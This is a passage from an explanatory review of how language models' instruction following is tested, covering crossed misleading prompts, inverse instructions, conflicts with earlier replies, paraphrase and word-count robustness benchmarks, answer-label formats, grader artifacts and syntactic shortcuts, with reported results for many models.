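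They also made the misleading prompts a proper crossed test by choosing sentences for which inference and the stated task always required opposite answers. In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe. The prompt asks whether the passage shares lots of words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The correct answer is yes, but someone doing inference would say no.

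The table gives the median share of answers that were correct *as inference*, so a low number in the "Misleading" column means that people or models followed the instruction.

| | Instructive | Misleading | Irrelevant | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| T0++ | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
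| Flan-T5 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

People did almost as well with irrelevant prompts as with instructive ones. They seem to check the second sentence against the first when they have no useful instruction. Doing the same doesn't show that a model lacks understanding, so this part of the 2021 argument fails.

The argument from misleading prompts still holds, because people mostly did what those prompts asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 mostly did natural language inference instead. GPT-4's median result was close to that of people, but its results varied across prompts. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 gave the inference answer to all five items, while people gave it to none.

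Even so, people often gave the inference answer to misleading prompts, although they surely understood a question such as whether a passage is in French. Carelessness was part of the reason, since the inference score was much lower among people who made no mistakes on control questions about the misleading tasks.

People may also reinterpret an instruction when the evidence suggests that the tester wants something else. In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues had students answer 32 questions each. One student was told to look for paraphrases but received feedback based on inference, and soon switched to inference. This student clearly knew what a paraphrase was, and was in much the same position as the 2021 models that trained on labelled examples. Another student was asked about grammar and received no feedback. Since nearly all the sentences were grammatical, this student decided that "grammar"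 might include whether the statement was true.

### Asking for the wrong, the opposite or the doubled answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, applied the design to newer models in July 2026. They used nine datasets covering three tasks, each with a standard and a non-standard instruction:

| Task | Standard instruction | Non-standard instruction |
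|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Choose the correct option | Choose an incorrect option |
| Positive or negative texts | Give the sentiment | Give the opposite sentiment |
| Arithmetic problems | Give the answer | Give twice the answer |

The models were five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction. Their main measure is a failure rate:

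failure rate = items with the usual answer under both instructions / items with the usual answer under the standard instruction

The "usual answer" is the correct answer to the original task. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under the standard instruction, and still gives the right answer to 60 of those 80 when told to give a wrong one, its failure rate is 60/80, or 75%.

Counting only questions that the model can answer can lower the measured failure rate considerably. When told to give the opposite of the true sentiment on one set of short informal texts, the largest model gave the true sentiment for 10.0% of all the texts, but for only 2.7% of those it could classify correctly. It had misjudged about 10% of the texts under the standard instruction, and reversing a wrong judgement produces the true label, so most of the apparent failures were probably attempts to follow the instruction.

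These are the failure rates for four of the nine datasets:

| Model size (parameters) | Reading comprehension | School science | Film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

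The 2-billion-parameter model answered 81% of the reading questions correctly under the standard instruction, but when told to give a wrong answer, it still gave the right one almost every time. The largest model nearly always followed the wrong-answer instruction on multiple-choice questions.

The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rates for reading comprehension and film reviews need careful interpretation because choosing at random would give about the same rates, 25% with four options and 50% with two. The film review rate is also an average over wordings that gave very different results. On a set of financial news sentences, the same model's failure rate differed by more than 80 percentage points between wordings.

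The arithmetic rates are harder to interpret because only the original answer counts as a failure, so a model that writes an unrelated number isn't counted as failing even though it hasn't doubled anything. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the 180 MultiArith problems, so its 21.5% rests on very few cases. The largest model solved 97% of them, so its 17.7% is much better evidence that it sometimes gave the original answer instead of the requested one.

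Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measure shows when a model fails but not why. A small model might not understand "incorrect" in this setting, or its tendency to choose the right answer might be too strong to override. Telling it "Do not answer B" would help separate these explanations, since that instruction leaves little to interpret. The models also couldn't reason before answering the multiple-choice questions, because the researchers took whichever of the four letters the model rated most likely as its next token. The results may not carry over to models that reason first, or to other model families.

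### Instructions that oppose training conventions

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, tested a wider range of habits with a benchmark they first released in September 2025. They listed the conventions that people follow when writing model replies for training, such as giving correct answers, using tidy formatting and explaining code with comments. They then wrote instructions that oppose these conventions. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. The 2025 version of *Inverse IFEval* gives examples:

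- answer ten easy questions, but get only five of them right
- explain traffic lights in three sentences that contain one, two and three typing errors
- give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs
- write a database command without comments

The 22 models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the English questions with 75.7%, followed by the smaller o3-mini with 74.7% and GPT-5 with 73.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.6% and Claude 4 Opus 67.2%, while the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning scored 30.4%. Language models graded the answers, and after the team tuned these graders, their grades matched those of human experts in 98% of validation cases.

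Some conventions were harder for the models to break than others. On the English questions, every model scored above 61% for code without comments, but scores for unusual formatting ranged from 16% to 73%. For deliberately wrong answers, o3-mini scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 31%.

Reasoning before the answer generally helped. When asked for deliberately wrong answers, the larger Qwen3 model scored 58.4% in its reasoning version and 21.9% in its non-reasoning version. But on questions with a hidden flaw, the reasoning version scored only 5.9%, compared with 34.8% for the non-reasoning version. One flawed question asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good reply points out the mistake instead of choosing an option. These questions test whether a model notices a problem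 rather than whether it follows an unusual instruction, so the overall score combines two different abilities.

*Inverse IFEval* also lacks matched pairs. A model that fails to put exactly three errors in a sentence never gets the same question with an ordinary instruction, so it could have failed because it counts poorly. Results on IFEval, an older benchmark with ordinary requests that a program can check, such as length limits, offer some indirect evidence. Among 15 models, the larger Qwen3 model without reasoning ranked 5th on IFEval and 15th on *Inverse IFEval*. It could evidently follow many precise instructions, so a general weakness at following instructions doesn't explain its low rank.

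### An instruction against a pattern of earlier replies

A language model may also pick up a habit within a single conversation, because text prediction rewards it for continuing patterns. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) included an early test of whether models follow an instruction to break a repetitive pattern. All the models of that time, including GPT-4, did poorly.

Camassa and Shiller's *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (May 2026) studies conflicts between a user's instruction and the assistant's apparent earlier replies. The user tells the model how to answer every question in the conversation, for example by always replying "USA". The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 exchanges in which the assistant appears to have replied "EU" each time, before asking a new question and letting the model answer.

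Some instructions required a fixed phrase, such as "USA" or "The earth is round". Others required a full reply, such as a Russian translation of each question after a series of French translations, or JavaScript code after a series of Python answers. The table gives the share of replies that followed the instruction, averaged over 12 conversation lengths, for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Full reply |
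|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 models | 27% | 43% |

Average compliance ranged from 1% to 99% for fixed phrases and from 4% to 70% for full replies. Scores for fixed phrases had no clear relation to scores on two standard benchmarks, one of scientific knowledge and one of instruction following. Camassa and Shiller can't explain why the Llama models did so well.

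To find out why full replies were easier, they ran two further tests on three models. In one, the model had to read each question and classify it with a single word. Compliance averaged 43%, close to the 39% for the "USA" instruction. In the other, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a set topic, and compliance averaged 57% or 69%, depending on the topic. Full replies were apparently easier because they varied, not because the model had to engage with the question. A single repeated word may be easier to copy.

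### Why an instruction can lose without being misunderstood

Camassa and Shiller's experiment measures whether the instruction or the earlier replies influence the model's reply more. If the model outputs "EU", the earlier replies had more influence, but the model may still have understood the instruction.

Results from Llama 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are good evidence that a model can fail to follow an instruction for reasons other than misunderstanding it. Llama 3.1 followed the full-reply instructions every time after one contrary exchange and almost never after 50, though the instructions were no harder to understand. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-phrase instructions when the phrase was true or expressed a love of being helpful, but only 6% when it was false or expressed a hatred of being helpful. The two kinds of phrase are about equally easy to understand, so the gap probably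 comes from what the model prefers to say.

Hermes-4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Camassa and Shiller give three examples of this reasoning. In one, Hermes-4 correctly restates the request for Russian, then concludes that the user must have meant French because all the earlier replies were in French. In another, it identifies the "EU" replies as mistakes and decides to answer "USA", but then outputs "EU". Written reasoning may not reveal everything that determines an answer, but both of these examples contain the correct instruction. Turning on reasoning raised compliance with full-reply instructions from 4% to 60% for Hermes-4 and from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2.

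Camassa and Shiller also told six models that the earlier replies were artificial and that they should return to the instruction once those replies stopped. Five models did better on the "USA" task, including Gemma-3 12B, which improved from 14% to 54%. The sixth, Llama 3.3, fell from 100% to 52%. A drop that large, averaged over many conversation lengths, is unlikely to be chance, though the researchers suggest it was noise from a small sample.

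Success can also be misleading when the instruction contains the required output. A model told to reply "USA" could comply by copying that word from the instruction instead of copying from the earlier replies. A Russian translation is better evidence because the model has to produce text that appears nowhere in the prompt.

It is sometimes right to let later text change the reading of an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, give the example of someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. The listener may reasonably leave the kettle alone. They told Qwen2.5-14B, an older open-weight model, to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". In sentences that would normally end in the second word, the average probability of the first word rose from 0% to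 59% across 870 word pairs. But one ordinary sentence about a mouse, placed after the instruction, made "mouse" the more likely ending again. The same sentence had little effect without the instruction. The model was responding to how the sentence related to the instruction, though a person would probably not have taken the sentence as cancelling it.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) measures more directly where such failures arise. The study gave models two conflicting tasks, one of which had priority, and sorted their failures by stage: recognising both tasks, choosing the one with priority, and producing the right response. For eight of the nine models, 69.1% to 98.2% of failures occurred at the last stage. Misunderstanding was the main problem only for Gemma4-12B, where 53.9% of failures came from not recognising the tasks or the inputs they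 applied to.

An instruction's position can also affect whether a model follows it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed two conflicting instructions inside realistic documents and messages. In 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model followed the later instruction more than half the time.

The newest models that Camassa and Shiller tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and stronger ones have appeared since. *IH-Benchmark* (July 2026) covers 32 model configurations, including GPT 5.4, and tests a related ability: obeying the higher-priority instruction when two conflict. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus scored between 97% and 100% on the parts where they did best. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output, such as a web page the model had retrieved, average compliance across all 32 configurations was about 70%. The best models can resolve such conflicts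 very reliably when the order of priority is clear. The order is less clear in Camassa and Shiller's conversations, because the earlier replies appear to be the model's own and the user never objects to them.

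## Saying the same instruction in different words

A paraphrase test changes an instruction's wording but keeps its meaning, and measures whether the model's response stays the same. SemVarBench did this for image models with reordered sentences. Researchers also use paraphrases to study a model's internal states.

The main difficulty is establishing that two wordings ask for the same thing. A one-line reply might satisfy "give me the gist of this report" but not "summarise this report", so a model that replies differently to the two may be responding to a real difference in meaning. Strictly, two instructions i and j are equivalent only if S(i) = S(j), meaning that exactly the same outputs satisfy both.

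In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, and discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether both versions asked for the same information, and a second model checked that each followed logically from the other. Human reviewers read about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test.

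Rewording typically changed a model's average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but many individual answers changed. For up to 23% of questions, the original wording got a different mark from most of the versions in its set. Answers were marked "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and some changes were between the last two. On one test, GPT-3.5's mark changed for 21.8% of questions, but it was right on only 9.1% with the original wording and 6.8% by majority mark, so at least 5.9% of questions must have changed between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

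### A requirement that a program can check

A requirement such as "exactly eight words" removes most of the difficulty, because a tester can ask for the same number of words in several ways and a program can apply the same check to every reply.

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such requirements in WISE (Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation), released in October 2026. WISE has 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. It combines every request with six wordings of the length requirement, and 13 models each gave three replies to every combination. The program counted every word in the reply, including any heading.

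The main results leave out two Gemini models, which gave very short replies whatever the wording, possibly because of how the software saved them. These are the averages for the other eleven models:

| Wording | Replies with exactly N words | Average error in words |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% | 0.91 |
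| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | 2.96 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% | 0.67 |

The second, third and fourth wordings did significantly worse than the plain one. The double negative in the last row caused no drop, and one of the two "avoid" sentences caused only a small one, so neither negation nor the word "avoid" is enough to cause a large drop.

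### Measuring robustness to wording

Let C(f) be the share of replies that comply when the requirement has wording f. Zhan and colleagues summarise a set of wordings with three measures:

mean compliance = average of C(f) over all the wordings

worst-form compliance = lowest C(f)

wording gap = highest C(f) − lowest C(f)

Across the six wordings, mean compliance was 42.5%, worst-form compliance was 28.9%, and the gap was 21.2 points. A benchmark using only the plain sentence would have reported 49.5%.

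The effect of wording varied widely between the models in these averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 54.7% of cases with the plain wording and 4.7% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Claude Opus 4.8 stayed between 78.3% and 82.3% on all six wordings.

Opus looked much less robust when Zhan and colleagues tried four more ways of excluding other lengths. Its compliance was 24.0% with "Use no word count except N", compared with 80.7% for the plain wording in the same experiment. Adding a wording can lower the worst-form score but can't raise it, so these scores are comparable between studies only if the studies use the same wordings.

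"Use no word count except N" was the hardest wording overall, with average compliance of 18.7%. Compared with the plain wording, it reversed the order of 13 of the 54 pairs of models that weren't tied (24.1%). In five of those 13 pairs, the models had been less than five points apart with the plain wording, so chance may explain some of those reversals. Chance is unlikely to explain Opus's fall from first place to fifth, behind four models it had led by at least 17 points.

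### Moving the number to the end

Zhan and colleagues tested whether negative wording was responsible by comparing the plain sentence with two longer affirmative ones. They used the nine models they could run with the same settings as before.

| Wording | Replies with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
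| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

An affirmative sentence with the number at the end did almost as badly as the "avoid" sentence. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a combination of features matters, including the sentence's length, the number's position and whether the sentence is negative.

Another possible explanation is the phrase "exactly N words". The three reworded sentences that contain it scored at most 6.7 points below the plain wording, while the eight that don't scored between 8.6 and 30.5 points below. Perhaps the models respond best to a phrase that was common in their training data, which would be a correlate of the requirement rather than its meaning. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that most models overfit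 to a small set of checkable requirements from familiar benchmarks and do worse on new ones. But there are only eleven reworded sentences here, and they also differ in other ways, so they can't establish that the phrase is the cause.

Different models had trouble with different sentences. Moving the number to the end reduced Opus's compliance from 80.7% to 35.7%, but the "avoid" sentence didn't reduce it. Compliance for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed almost the same when the number was at the end and dropped by about 15 points with "avoid".

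### Whether the models misread or miscount

A model may fail because it misunderstands the wording or because it can't produce exactly eight words. Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether the plain sentence and five of the sentences worded in terms of avoiding or excluding required exactly N words. At least 90% of the judgements for each sentence were "yes". All the judgements were "yes" for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models complied with it 12.2 points less often than with the plain wording.

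The five people evidently found the sentences clear, but the question suggested the intended reading to them, and they didn't judge the double negative. Their answers also don't show that the models understood the sentences.

The models' success with the double negative is weak evidence that they understood it. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" contains the whole plain instruction, so a model that ignored "Do not fail to" would still comply.

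There is good evidence that exact counts are hard to carry out. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, asked models for texts of between 1 and 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 hit the exact length in 1.9% of cases, and in 94.2% when the prompt told it to write a countdown number before each word. The countdown prompt also explained the rules in detail, but GPT-4.1 probably hadn't misunderstood "exactly 300 words" in the first place. In a similar case, Claude 4.7 failed to keep exact word counts across revisions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) attributes this failure to execution, because the model had grasped the required structure.

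However, writing eight words is the same task whichever sentence asks for it. Difficulty with counting can explain why compliance was only 49.5% with the plain wording, but it can't by itself explain why compliance fell to 28.9% with "avoid". The wording must also affect which length the model aims for or how closely it keeps to that length.

The size of the errors gives some indication of whether the models missed the requested length or disregarded it. If exact replies count as errors of zero, the average failed reply missed by about 1.4 words with the plain wording and 4.2 words with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". The average was between 1.3 and 1.6 for the other four wordings in the first experiment. This suggests that with "Do not use more or fewer than N words", the models mostly aimed for the right length but missed it more often. With the "avoid" wording, they seem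 to have disregarded the length altogether in some replies. Asked for the square root of 64 in five words, Mistral Small answered "Eight times eight equals sixty-four" to the plain wording and just "8" to the "avoid" wording.

The results for a second requirement, to use a given word exactly once, are clearer evidence of misreading. Six models complied in 77.4% of cases with a plain wording, 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. Across these six models and a seventh, 22.8% of replies left the word out entirely with the plain wording, compared with 58.9% with the "avoid" wording. A model would make this mistake if it took "avoid" to apply to the word itself.

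Zhan and colleagues also tried a looser requirement of 8 to 12 words. For the same six models, the drop from the plain wording to "avoid" was 8.8 points, compared with 24.6 points for exact counts. Some of the wording's effect may therefore come from less careful counting, which matters less when several lengths are acceptable. But an ordinary one-sentence answer often has 8 to 12 words, so a model that ignored the requirement could pass.

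Three further tests would help separate misreading from miscounting:

- Add the countdown to each wording. If "avoid" still does much worse when counting is easy, misreading is the likely cause.
- Ask the model separately how many words the instruction allows. A wrong answer would be good evidence of misreading. A right answer would be weaker evidence against it, because a model can state a rule correctly and then not apply it.
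- Compare "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" with "Do not answer using exactly eight words". A model that writes eight words for both is responding to the familiar phrase and ignoring the negation.

Zhan and colleagues limited replies to 120 tokens and ran GPT-5.5 without reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that can draft an answer and count its words before replying.

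### Ten versions of each prompt

The wordings in WISE are deliberately varied, and some are ones that few people would use. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested more ordinary variations in December 2025. Their benchmark, IFEval++, takes the 541 prompts of IFEval and adds nine "cousin prompts" to each, which a language model wrote:

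- Three reword the prompt and keep its requirements.
- Three add another requirement that is compatible with the original ones.
- Three change the requirement slightly, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or put the same requirement in a different task.

A language model, given the grading program's code, checked every new prompt for errors. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 faulty prompts.

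The main measure, reliable@k, is the share of the 541 groups of related prompts in which a model's replies to all k prompts pass the program's checks. For four of the 46 models, the table gives reliable@1 for the original prompts, reliable@4 for the originals with each kind of cousin separately, and reliable@10 for the originals with all their cousins.

| Model | Original only | With 3 rewordings | With 3 added requirements | With 3 changed requirements or tasks | All 10 |
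|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable model, but its score fell by 17.5 points from the original prompts alone to all ten versions, meaning the original and its nine cousins. Six of the cousins change something other than the wording, so most of this drop isn't evidence about wording alone. With only the rewordings, GPT-5 lost 5.5 points and Llama 3.3 lost 3.2.

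Even these smaller drops need a baseline, because passing four prompts is harder than passing one. GPT-5 failed 4.1% of the original prompts. If a model failed at that rate at random, it would pass all four prompts in a group 85% of the time and all ten 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than this on both measures, so its failures were concentrated in certain groups. Comparing the four-prompt score with the score for four runs of an identical prompt would show how much of the loss came from the new wording.

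Dong and colleagues suggest that rewordings mainly test whether a model understands an instruction, while added or changed requirements also make the reply harder to plan and write. That fits the smaller losses on rewordings. The results probably differ from WISE partly because ordinary rewordings often keep familiar phrases such as "at least 400 words", and partly because a minimum length is much easier to meet than an exact one.

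Dong and colleagues could adjust the amount of reasoning in four models. More reasoning usually helped, especially with GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. The researchers judged from the written reasoning that the models had often used it to work out what the user wanted.

### Changing the labels on answer options

An instruction can also stay almost the same while the symbols it refers to change. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with the options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV. They told the models to reply with only the letter, number or Roman numeral of the correct option. On MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, average accuracy was 63.06% with numbers, 42.16% with letters and 32.62% with Roman numerals.

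The size of the effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 80.60% with numbers and 8.40% with Roman numerals, while the largest OLMo 2 model's scores differed by only 1.16 points across the three formats. Lim and Lim compressed all the models to fit on one graphics card, which may have affected the results, and they tested the 70-billion-parameter models on only 5% of the questions.

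A low score can reflect the wrong kind of label rather than missing knowledge, because Lim and Lim counted a reply as correct only if it exactly matched the label of the right option. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, 98.8% of replies used a permitted label when the labels were numbers, but only 51.2% did when they were letters and 44.1% when they were Roman numerals. Many models gave a number instead. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model replied with a permitted letter in 15.0% of cases, and with either a letter or a number in 91.0%. Adding three solved examples to the prompt did not significantly improve the results.

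"B" satisfies one version of the instruction and "2" satisfies another, so this isn't strictly a paraphrase test. A model that always answers with a number fails on sensitivity to meaning rather than invariance to wording.

### When a grader misses a valid answer

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates changed the instructions, the option labels or the requested form of the answer, but not the question. Hua and colleagues graded the same tasks with older methods, which compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options or looked for text in an expected form. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

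On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the older method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 when the language model was the grader. The paper gives the range with the language model as 17 points, but 12 scores can't be that far apart with such a small standard deviation, so the correct figure may be 1.7. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

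A program that gives "fifty years" only half marks when the expected answer is "50 years" makes a model look inconsistent when only its phrasing has changed. Using a program does not in itself cause this problem. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognised equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the language model's.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong, which they take as evidence of stability. For the other 27%, the template changed the result, and on an especially hard science test that share was 48%. Like Faghih and colleagues, they found that averages stayed stable while many individual answers changed.

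Their objection applies to only some of the other results:

- **WISE's word counts:** The objection hardly applies, because a reply that has nine words when the instruction asks for eight is not a valid answer in another form. Introductory phrases such as "Here is" could have pushed some replies over the limit, but they appeared in fewer than 0.4% of replies in the experiment with the avoiding and excluding sentences.
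- **IFEval++:** Its programs mostly check the form that the prompt requires, so a valid answer in a different form isn't an issue there either. The programs can still contain mistakes.
- **The option labels:** The objection applies if the scores are supposed to measure knowledge, since a model that answers "2" instead of "B" may know the answer. As a measure of whether the model followed the instruction to give a letter, the strict grading is fair, except when it rejects a reply such as "B." for the full stop.

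Hua and colleagues' own grader has the opposite limitation. Some of their templates asked for a fixed sentence, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, but the grader checked only whether the choice was right, so a model could get full marks without ever using that sentence.

Another WISE experiment shows how a checking program can be too strict. Zhan and colleagues asked six models to reply only in JSON, a structured data format, with specified field names. Compliance was 13.1% with the plain wording and 20.6% with "avoid", the reverse of the pattern for word counts. Nearly all the failures were replies that the program couldn't read as JSON. In the published examples, the JSON looks valid but is inside the markers that chat programs use to display code. Removing those markers before checking might have made the effect of wording much smaller, although a user's software that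 needs bare JSON couldn't read these replies either.

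## Keeping an instruction's form and removing its meaning

A tester can also remove an instruction's meaning, keep its form, and see whether the model's score drops. If it doesn't, the model didn't need the meaning to reach that score, and something else in the prompt or in the model's earlier training was enough.

A model that does well without an instruction's meaning may still use the meaning when it is there. This problem came up in the inference task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Models that saw only the second sentence did better than chance, so some second sentences evidently gave the answer away. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took pairs with such second sentences and edited the first sentence so that the right answer changed. Models trained on both sentences could still use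 the first one, even when the second pointed strongly to the old answer. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on this kind of shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

### Task definitions cut down to a list of labels

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) removed the meaning from instructions during training. The work is dated, since their main model was a version of T5 with 770 million parameters. They used a public collection of more than 800 language tasks and tested the model on tasks it hadn't trained on. Each prompt contained a definition of the task, two worked examples and a new input.

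For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the stripped definition listed only the permitted labels. One full definition instructed the model to read a short story with two possible middle sentences and answer 1 or 2 to pick the one that made the story implausible. The stripped version was "Label: 1. Label: 2." Most other tasks required free text, and Kung and Peng deleted their definitions entirely.

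Models trained and tested with stripped definitions did almost as well as models trained and tested with full ones. For LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on tasks with fixed answers was 59.2% with full definitions and 56.6% with stripped ones. On free-text tasks, its score for overlap with a reference answer was 48.8 with full definitions and 45.8 with stripped ones.

Kung and Peng also found that after training on one example per task, the small model got 43% of the fixed-answer questions right, about the same as the 42.6% expected from picking a permitted label at random. The untrained model scored about 13%, largely because it gave a permitted label 27% of the time, compared with 97% after training. Most of this early improvement could therefore have come from learning the answer format. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, clearly better than guessing.

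However, the worked examples stayed in the prompt, and they can reveal the task. Anyone who sees that "soda : can. water : ?" has the answer "bottle" can work out what to do without a definition. A list of labels such as "positive" and "negative" can also reveal the task. So the stripped prompts often no longer stated the task but still contained some information about it.

The models trained on stripped definitions were also never trained on full ones. Their scores show that full definitions weren't necessary, but not that the other models ignored them. A fairer way to test whether a model uses a definition is to change the definition after the model has been trained. Kung and Peng did this with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Stripping the definitions lowered its accuracy on fixed-answer tasks only from 45.1% to 41.7%, but its score on free-text tasks fell from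 44.4 to 34.8, so it was evidently using the definitions of the free-text tasks.

Training with rewards has since raised a similar puzzle. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that rewarding a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random raised its score on a set of 500 problems by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Something other than the information in the rewards must have produced most of the gain, but researchers still disagree about what. One possible explanation is that the model had memorized test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them after seeing the first 60% of each. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

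### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (September 2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to rely on a sentence's grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" share a pattern, but the second makes no sense.

They built their own training data, in four steps:

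1. They took facts derived from Wikipedia, such as the pair Paris and France. The facts covered relations such as country, occupation and genre, in four areas: places, people, organisations and creative works.
2. They gave each relation its own grammatical pattern and wrote sentences to fit. For the country relation, one sentence was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", which the model had to complete with "France".
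3. They trained OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples.
4. They tested each model with five kinds of wording. In half of the tests, a fact appeared in wording based on its own relation's pattern, and in the other half it appeared in wording from a different subject area, such as a country fact in a sentence made for genres.

These results are for the 13-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to follow instructions. A score of 1 means it always gave the expected answer.

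| Wording | Example for the country relation | Own area | Another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Nonsense | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
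| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Shaib and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to link grammatical patterns with subject areas, and that this link can override meaning. The first row is good evidence that the sentence frame mattered, because the fact was the same in both columns and changing the frame cut the score by more than half.

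Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the training sentences from stating the relation, so that a phrase like "is located in" would not reveal that the answer was a place. As a result, only the sentence's frame indicated whether to supply a country, a continent or a genre, and the model learned to rely on it. When the 7-billion-parameter model saw Catalonia in a frame made for asking what kind of thing something is, it answered "province". The answer scored as correct was "Spain", but "province" is a sensible reply given the training.

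The experiment therefore shows that models learn from form when form is reliable and nothing else is available. Finding out whether a model follows form over a stated meaning requires a crossed test, in which the two conflict. A tester could train a model on sentences that name the relation, using one fixed pattern for each relation, and then ask about countries in the pattern previously used for genres.

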